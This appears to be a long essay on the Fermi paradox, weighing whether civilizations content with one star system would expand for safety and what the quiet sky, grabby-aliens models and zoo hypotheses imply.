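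A civilization is therefore least likely to start wanting growth if it fixes its values early, controls its launchers and forbids its outposts to found others. A decision by its leaders would not be enough, since Augustus advised Rome to stop expanding and it did so for only 29 years.

### No need to grow

A civilization would not need more systems if its home could supply it indefinitely. Ćirković argues that it could stay even after its star dies. Fusion converts less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy. The dead star's gravity can supply at least ten times as much energy, and an efficient civilization could draw on it for far longer than the star shone.

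Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, argue that exponential growth may not be sustainable for any intelligent species. Human populations that grew exponentially have often used up their resources, and some collapsed. Others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, grew slowly but were no less intelligent. Civilizations elsewhere may therefore have slowed down or collapsed before filling the galaxy. *The Grass of the Universe* (2024) explains Haqq-Misra and Baum's deeper objection, that people expect aliens to expand because they misread human history as a steady series of colonial conquests.

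Geometry supports part of this argument. If a civilization's energy use grows by a fraction r each year and comes from all the stars inside a sphere of radius R, the edge of the sphere has to move outwards at rR/3. The edge would have to move faster than light once R exceeded 3/r light years. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calls this the "Asimov Limit". At 1% growth a year, the limit is 300 light years. A civilization that started with one system would need all 270,000 systems within that distance after about 1,250 years. Its growth would then have to slow down, and Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that the civilization might collapse instead.

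This gives a contented civilization a good reason not to depend on growth, but it offers less protection than it may seem to against civilizations that do. A neighbour that collapsed after expanding 300 light years would already have reached everyone closer than that. It also need not collapse. If its border moved outwards at a steady speed, its territory would grow with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth but has no limit within the galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum themselves say that a slow-growing civilization could still colonize space.

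Expansion might also stop on its own. The physicist Geoffrey Landis modelled it in 1998 as percolation, the process by which water seeps through porous rock and sometimes gets stuck. In his model, only some colonies start new ones, and if too few do, expansion ends. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (2014) applied this idea to nearby stars instead of a uniform grid. It found that large civilizations could coexist with empty regions even when ships had a short range and colonies often failed to start new ones.

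An expansion in which settlements found further settlements would need luck to stop at a chosen size. Suppose, ignoring distance, that each settlement founds m others on average. If m is below 1, the expansion ends with an average of 1/(1 − m) systems, which is ten when m is 0.9 and a thousand when m is 0.999. If m is 1.01 and the number founded by each settlement varies at random, about one expansion in 50 never ends. A civilization that wants exactly ten systems should therefore launch every outpost from home and let none of them launch others.

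Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found another weakness in models like these, which is that nearly all of them treat the stars as fixed. Stars move and carry settlements past new neighbours, so gaps that ships could not cross eventually close. Even with slow ships, a wave of settlement would cross the galaxy in at most 300 million years.

Their own model offers a different reason why settlements might not fill the galaxy, which is that they die. If T_s is how long a settlement lasts on average, and T_l is the time between successful launches, the fraction of suitable systems with a living settlement settles at

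1 − T_l/T_s.

If a settlement lasts a million years and launches every 210,000 years, the fraction is 79%. If it lasts only 125,000 years, it usually dies before it can launch, so the formula no longer applies and the expected fraction is zero.

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues ran a simulation with those last numbers and 10,000 systems, and some settlements survived anyway. Where suitable systems happened to lie close together, they kept resettling one another, and clusters of tens of systems lasted for several million years with large empty regions around them. An average system had an 89% chance of going at least a million years without being settled. So a group of systems can stay settled many times longer than a single settlement lasts, without spreading through the galaxy.

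This is the best evidence that a small settled region can last, but it applies poorly to a contented civilization. The gaps exist because settlements are short-lived. If settlements lasted a billion years and still launched every 210,000 years, they would fill 99.98% of suitable systems. The model also counts a settlement as dead once it permanently stops launching for any reason, and then lets others move in. A contented settlement would still be living there and would object to newcomers. And because the model leaves out motives and war, no cluster faces a hostile neighbour.

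A civilization therefore does not need to grow if it gets enough energy from its home, can replace its losses from nearby, and faces an outside danger that stays constant. It has the least control over the last of these.

### No one able to force growth

A civilization that has stopped expanding can start again without conquest only while the systems around it are empty. Suppose it holds the 100 systems within about 22 light years. An expander that reached this territory at 1% of light speed would surround it in a little over 4,000 years. An expander from anywhere in the galaxy could arrive long before the Sun leaves its present phase.

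An enclosed civilization would be too weak to resist a power that held the rest of the galaxy, even if defence were far easier than attack. In Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer's simulation, small civilizations survived in the gaps between a larger one's colonies, but only because the larger one had stopped expanding.

Enclosure could also make the civilization safer. The larger power would keep other expanders out, leaving the civilization with one neighbour instead of many. San Marino has kept its independence for centuries although Italian territory surrounds it. The larger power would gain little by taking the zone, since 100 systems would add only a billionth to a hundred billion. But a power with unbounded values would still want the zone unless conquering it used up more resources than it yielded or it was worth more as a neighbour.

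Small civilizations might instead prevent anyone from building an empire. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), a survey by Ćirković, mentions a proposal by the engineer Bob Parkinson that efficient city-states could contain would-be empires. The survey treats this as a separate explanation for the absence of interstellar empires, because it doesn't depend on expansion taking too many resources.

Whether neighbours could contain an expander would depend on how fast it spread. Suppose it starts with one system and has 20 contented neighbours with 100 systems each. The neighbours together hold more systems than the expander until it reaches 2,000, which would fill a sphere about 58 light years in radius. If its border moved at 1% of light speed, it would take 5,800 years to get that far, long enough for its neighbours to notice, exchange messages and act. At half the speed of light it would take 117 years,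 and some neighbours might not yet have received replies to their messages.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi asks what could prevent competition from pushing the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people on the same land, so over thousands of years they displaced or absorbed nearly everyone who lived by foraging. Some hunter-gatherers kept their way of life on remote islands, such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean, because for a long time the sea kept farmers away, but their contentment would not have protected them once ships arrived.

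Assadi names three things that could stop competition from determining the outcome: a world government, strong cooperation between independent powers, or a strong advantage for defence. He notes that the problem would return whenever civilizations from two planets met. A common government would be very hard to maintain between stars because orders would take years to arrive, which leaves cooperation and a defensive advantage.

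A civilization that relies on agreements needs one with every dangerous neighbour, while a strong enough defence would protect it from all of them. Suppose each agreement independently has a 30% chance of lasting, and there is a 60% chance that defence is strong enough to make agreements unnecessary. With five expansionist neighbours, the chance that all five agreements last is about one in 400. The chance that some neighbour will be able to force the civilization to grow is therefore almost exactly 40%, the chance that defence is too weak. Making defence strong enough is also hard, because the strength needed depends on how large the neighbours have become.

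## What does the quiet sky say about defensive expansion?

Astronomers have found no sign of a technological civilization anywhere but on Earth. This is the only observation from beyond our planet that bears on whether civilizations content with one star system expand. If they expand for safety anyway, any civilization old enough and close enough to reach us should have arrived by now. None seems to have, so either no such civilizations arose nearby, or they stayed at home, or they came and we haven't noticed.

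### What astronomers have ruled out

A civilization that collects starlight has to shed the energy as heat, which telescopes can detect as infrared light. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, modelled the stars, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies and looked for infrared light that these could not explain. None of the galaxies needed alien collectors to explain its light. They conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain collectors taking a quarter of the starlight. In a galaxy that forms few new stars and has no bright black hole, collectors could typically be taking at most 0.3% of the starlight.

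In our galaxy, a search of about five million stars found seven with unexplained infrared light. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (*Project Hephaistos*, 2026) pointed the James Webb Space Telescope at two of them and found a distant galaxy almost directly behind each star, which accounts for the extra light. If the other five are also false alarms, at most 6.7 stars in ten million have a detectable swarm of collectors, according to *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026). That would still allow up to 67,000 such swarms in a galaxy of a hundred billion stars.

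These searches provide little evidence about expansion for defence. If every star in the Milky Way had a common-sense utopia using 10^17 watts, these utopias would together give off about 10^28 watts of heat, which is a billionth of the galaxy's light and about three million times less than the 0.3% limit. Police probes would give off far less. Curtis and colleagues' result is evidence against civilizations that use up what they take, which a contented civilization has no reason to do.

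The solar system is a better place to look for evidence. Crawford (2026) points out in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* that nobody can ever have taken over the Earth for their own purposes, or we would not be here. But our existence does not rule out guards that left living planets alone. We would be here whether or not they had come, so a thorough search that found none would be real evidence that they had not.

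### Every civilization and every faction

Armstrong and Sandberg ran their launch calculations backwards to count the galaxies from which a probe could already have reached us. The number depends on how fast the probes travel and how long ago they left.

| Time since launch | Probes at 50% of light speed | At 80% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 263,000 galaxies | 1.03 million | 1.89 million |
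| 2 billion years | 2.57 million | 9.63 million | 16.7 million |
| 5 billion years | 76.9 million | 245 million | 388 million |

A head start of two billion years is a reasonable assumption. According to Crawford, the average rocky planet in our galaxy is about 2.5 billion years older than the Earth.

Armstrong and Sandberg think the usual explanation for the quiet sky, that aliens don't want to expand, is "perhaps stretching credulity". It would have to be true of every civilization and every faction within each one, whatever their values, and stay true as those values changed, even though most of these civilizations would never have been in contact.

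Let N be the number of old civilizations that could have reached us, and f the fraction that expand without limit. If they decide independently, the chance that none has come is about

e^(−Nf).

If each of the 2.57 million galaxies in the table's middle row had produced just one old civilization, we would have at least an even chance of finding our solar system empty only if fewer than one in 3.7 million expanded.

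If civilizations are common, whether contented ones expand out of fear hardly matters to the puzzle of the quiet sky. By the same formula, even if they all stayed at home, one ambitious civilization in every 100,000 would be enough for about 26 expansions to have reached us. Something other than motive would then have to explain the silence, so we could not infer from it what contented civilizations do.

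Motive matters if civilizations are rare. Suppose only one old civilization arose per million galaxies, so that N is about 2.6. If one in ten of them expands, there is a 77% chance that nobody has come. If fear drives all of them to expand, the chance is 8%. The empty solar system would then be about ten times likelier if one in ten expands than if all do, which is fairly strong evidence against universal defensive expansion. But N is uncertain by many powers of ten, so nobody can say whether civilizations are that rare.

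The discussion so far concerns unlimited expansion. A civilization that stopped at 100 systems would hold a billionth of the galaxy, and even a million such civilizations would together hold only 0.1% of it. The Sun would very probably lie outside all of their territories, so the quiet sky is almost no evidence against a small defensive buffer.

Ivliev treats probes as insurance. If p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would end a civilization confined to one place, V the value it puts on surviving, and c what it expects to lose by running a modest programme of probes, the programme is worthwhile when pV > c. He thinks c is so small that only a civilization with unusual values would refuse. But he counts only the energy the probes would use. A civilization that is afraid of its own probes would also include that danger in c, which might then no longer be small.

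This is also a gap in the argument about uniform motives. It is hard to believe that millions of unconnected civilizations all prefer to stay home, but they could easily all face the same danger. If self-replicating probes are as dangerous as Sagan and Newman believed, careful civilizations everywhere would stay home even if they had nothing else in common. Reckless ones would expand anyway, and their probes might reach us even if their makers did not survive.

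### The grabby aliens model

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe. They suppose that evolution has to pass several "hard steps", each of which would normally take much longer than a planet lasts. The chance of passing n of them in time t is then proportional to tⁿ. Their middle estimate for n is 6, based partly on the timing of events in the Earth's past. With that estimate, a planet that stayed habitable ten times as long as ours would be a million times more likely to produce a civilization. Some stars last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so nearly all civilizations should arise much later than ours did.

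Their explanation is that grabby civilizations will soon have filled the universe, so anybody who arises independently has to do so before then. They estimate each of the model's three parameters from something we can observe. They get the number of hard steps from the Earth's history. They get the rate at which grabby civilizations appear from today's date, by treating humans as typical of species that might become grabby. They get the speed of expansion from the fact that we see no grabby civilizations.

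"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilizations now control 40% to 50% of the universe, that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

Hanson and colleagues argue that we don't see grabby civilizations, even if they have already taken half the universe, because they expand at more than half the speed of light. Suppose a civilization expands at speed v, and c is the speed of light. Of all the places and times from which light could have reached us by now, a fraction (v/c)³ are starting points from which its craft would also have reached us, ignoring the expansion of the universe. Their arrival would have prevented us from arising, so we could exist and see the civilization coming only if it had started from one of the rest. Those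 make up 87.5% of starting points at half the speed of light, but only 3% at 99% of the speed of light.

The few visible expanding civilizations would look large. Hanson writes in *Why We Can’t See Grabby Aliens*, on Overcoming Bias, "Either we see them huge, or not at all." If a civilization started a billion light years away 1.05 billion years ago and has expanded at 90% of the speed of light ever since, its territory would now appear as a disc about 27 times as wide as the full Moon.

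A reader of that post objected that speed alone explains the silence, since anything that travels at nearly the speed of light is invisible until it arrives. The objection is fair, because the silence is consistent with the model but isn't evidence for it. The evidence has to come from our early arrival, and whether we are early depends on whether complex life can arise around small, long-lived stars. If it can't, humans may not be early at all, and no deadline would be needed to explain our timing.

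The speed argument also applies only to fast expanders. A civilization that expands for safety at 1% of the speed of light, and visibly alters what it holds, would almost always be visible long before it arrived. The empty sky is therefore good evidence that this kind of defensive expansion is rare.

Hanson and colleagues say much less about quiet civilizations. They assume that these last a million years on average, and that one in every R of them gives rise to a grabby civilization within about ten million years. They assume the others have little effect and don't stand in a grabby civilization's way. At their middle estimate, we should expect at least one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if R is above 10,000, and one to exist now only if R is above ten million.

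If Armstrong and Sandberg are right that fear makes nearly every civilization expand, R is close to 1. With R at 2.5, the chance that our galaxy ever had another civilization would be about one in 4,000. So the grabby model is consistent with every civilization expanding for defence, as long as civilizations are extremely rare and expand fast.

A contented civilization with police probes doesn't fit the model's categories. It is quiet, but it would stop grabby civilizations from arising around it, which Hanson and colleagues assume quiet ones never do. Police probes also wouldn't explain why humans are early, because young species could keep appearing under their guard for as long as stars shine.

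### Would a civilization that wants only safety hide?

Armstrong suggested in *Hidden universal expansion* that an expander might conceal itself by building nothing visible until it had surrounded any inhabited planet in its path. If the people there saw it coming, they might have a century to build ships and flee, and over billions of years in flight they might develop weapons to use against it.

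In reply to a comment, Armstrong agreed that this explains our silent sky only if we are in the short interval between the arrival of an expander's light and that of the expander itself. Another reader argued that anyone who cares about colonizing space should do so as fast as possible anyway, so hiding would change nothing. A contented civilization would gain even less from hiding, because it isn't trying to take the planet, and fugitives who leave the region threaten its home less than neighbours who stay.

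Other motives could keep an expander quiet permanently. It might want to study young civilizations without influencing them. It might fear a stronger power that it hasn't detected, as in the dark forest hypothesis. It might spread thinly to avoid quarrels among its own settlements. Or it might observe a truce in which everybody leaves most systems alone, much as countries leave the high seas unclaimed because the others would band together against any country that tried to claim them.

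Some of these motives suit a civilization that wants only safety, and hiding its guards would also make them harder to attack. But a hidden guard deters nobody, because a species that doesn't know about a ban on building probes can't obey it. The guard would have to use force where a warning might have been enough. A truce works only if the parties can see each other keeping it. So a civilization with weak neighbours has reason to announce its rules, while one that fears a stronger power has reason to stay silent.

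One argument for quiet expansion comes from counting observers. Grabby civilizations prevent species like ours from arising, but quiet ones may leave thousands of them to evolve. Quiet expansion therefore has a large advantage under the self-indication assumption, which holds that we should think ourselves likelier to live in a universe with more observers like us. Hanson and colleagues note that the same assumption favours large values of R. But it would favour a universe full of civilizations that stay at home just as much, so we can't use it to determine whether contented ones expand. Philosophers also disagree about whether the assumption is sound.

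### Zoos and interdicts

The astronomer John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis in 1973, suggesting that aliens know about us and deliberately keep out of sight. The interdict hypothesis, from 1987, adds a ban on contact for the aliens' sake as well as ours. Crawford thinks that if the absence of aliens is a real puzzle, the answer may be "the zoo hypothesis or nothing", where "nothing" means that technological species have always been very rare. He leans towards rarity because he sees no reason why many separate species would all follow the same rules.

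Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, tested how easily civilizations could agree on a galaxy-wide ban on contact. He simulated civilizations scattered through a ring of the galaxy and grouped two together if a signal from the older one could reach the younger before it had developed its own customs. Usually several groups formed. A single group became likely only if civilizations typically lasted much longer than a million years and appeared close together in time. Since a single message or spacecraft would break the ban, he concluded that one group had probably imposed any such ban on the rest.

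A contented civilization with enough guards could impose a common policy on the others. In Forgan's model, civilizations influence one another only by signals, but a guard already in a system could enforce the policy even if the inhabitants didn't share its customs. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that this version doesn't require every civilization to have the same motives, because a single early decision-maker could have set the policy for all of them. A civilization ten million years ahead of its neighbours could have put a probe at every star in the galaxy before they arose, even if the probes travelled at only 1% of the speed of light. Fear gives it a motive to do this, but a guard at every star is far more than a modest buffer.

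Hanson described something close to this in *UFOs*, on Overcoming Bias, where he tried to show that alien craft near the Earth are not a crazy idea. He imagines that a rock carried simple life into the cluster of thousands of stars in which the Sun was born, and that a civilization arose around one of those stars millions of years ago, before any of the others. This civilization doesn't colonize, but it travels to the other stars from the cluster to enforce a rule against large, visible expansion. He suggests that it shows itself only in glimpses, hoping that we will look up to it and copy its restraint. He prefers this scenario to a galaxy-wide agreement to hide, which he thinks is too much of a conspiracy.

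Hanson doesn't claim that this story is true. Crawford has looked at the case for unexplained aerial sightings and finds no persuasive evidence, or logical reason, to connect them with aliens. The story does at least answer the objection about secret bans, because in it the aliens let us see just enough to guess the rule.

Evidence against a zoo is hard to get, because keepers who hide could leave any search empty. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) therefore separates a testable version, in which alien objects sit unnoticed somewhere in the solar system, from an untestable one, in which aliens are determined to hide. But keepers who want to control us, and not just watch, must eventually act. If humans settled several neighbouring systems without interference, they would have good evidence that nobody was enforcing a ban on expansion nearby.

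### Quiet without trying

In his "quiet expansion filter", Ivliev expects successful expanders to send small probes that sleep for long periods, rarely transmit and use little energy. The probes would be hard to see because they are small, whether or not anybody meant to hide them. This version best fits a civilization content with one star, which would get the benefit of secrecy without giving anything up.

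But he doesn't use quietness to explain why we see nobody. He lists four possible explanations: no old civilization with self-sustaining space industry arose close enough to reach us, such civilizations spread very sparsely, their probes are here but too faint to detect, or some universal rule prevents them from sending any. He thinks the first is the simplest, since the others need more coordination or luck. His hypothesis therefore combines two separate claims, that old spacefaring civilizations are rare and that their expansion would be quiet.

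This makes Ivliev's argument difficult to test as a whole. An old alien probe on the Moon would support his claim about quietness and refute his claim about rarity. A galaxy full of collectors would refute the claim about quietness. If astronomers searched the best hiding places and found nothing, he would take that as support for rarity and could still be right that any expansion would have been quiet, so continued silence could not count against him.

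### What could tell the explanations apart

The quiet sky is weak evidence about whether contented civilizations expand, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose we give equal weight to four possibilities: old civilizations are extremely rare, they are common but stay at home, they are common and control the galaxy in secret, or they are common and expand visibly. Contented civilizations expand in the last two cases and not in the second, and if civilizations are rare, we might call it even odds. That gives a 62.5% chance that contented civilizations expand. The empty sky rules out visible expansion, which lowers the chance to 50%. A different choice of starting weights would change the answer much more.

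We could learn more from searches in the solar system. Crawford describes a proposal to look for microscopic specks of unusual alloys in lunar soil. Any species that mines asteroids would produce clouds of debris. Starlight would push the smallest pieces out into the galaxy, and no quarantine around the Earth could stop them. A cubic metre of lunar soil may be enough to start putting limits on how many such species there have been. That would help to show whether civilizations are rare, but not whether they expand, because a civilization that mined only its own asteroids would produce the same dust.

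An intact alien machine in our solar system would show that someone had sent it between the stars. But a civilization that stayed at home and sent out sentinels could have left it as easily as one that had claimed our system. To tell which, investigators would have to work out what the machine could do besides watch.
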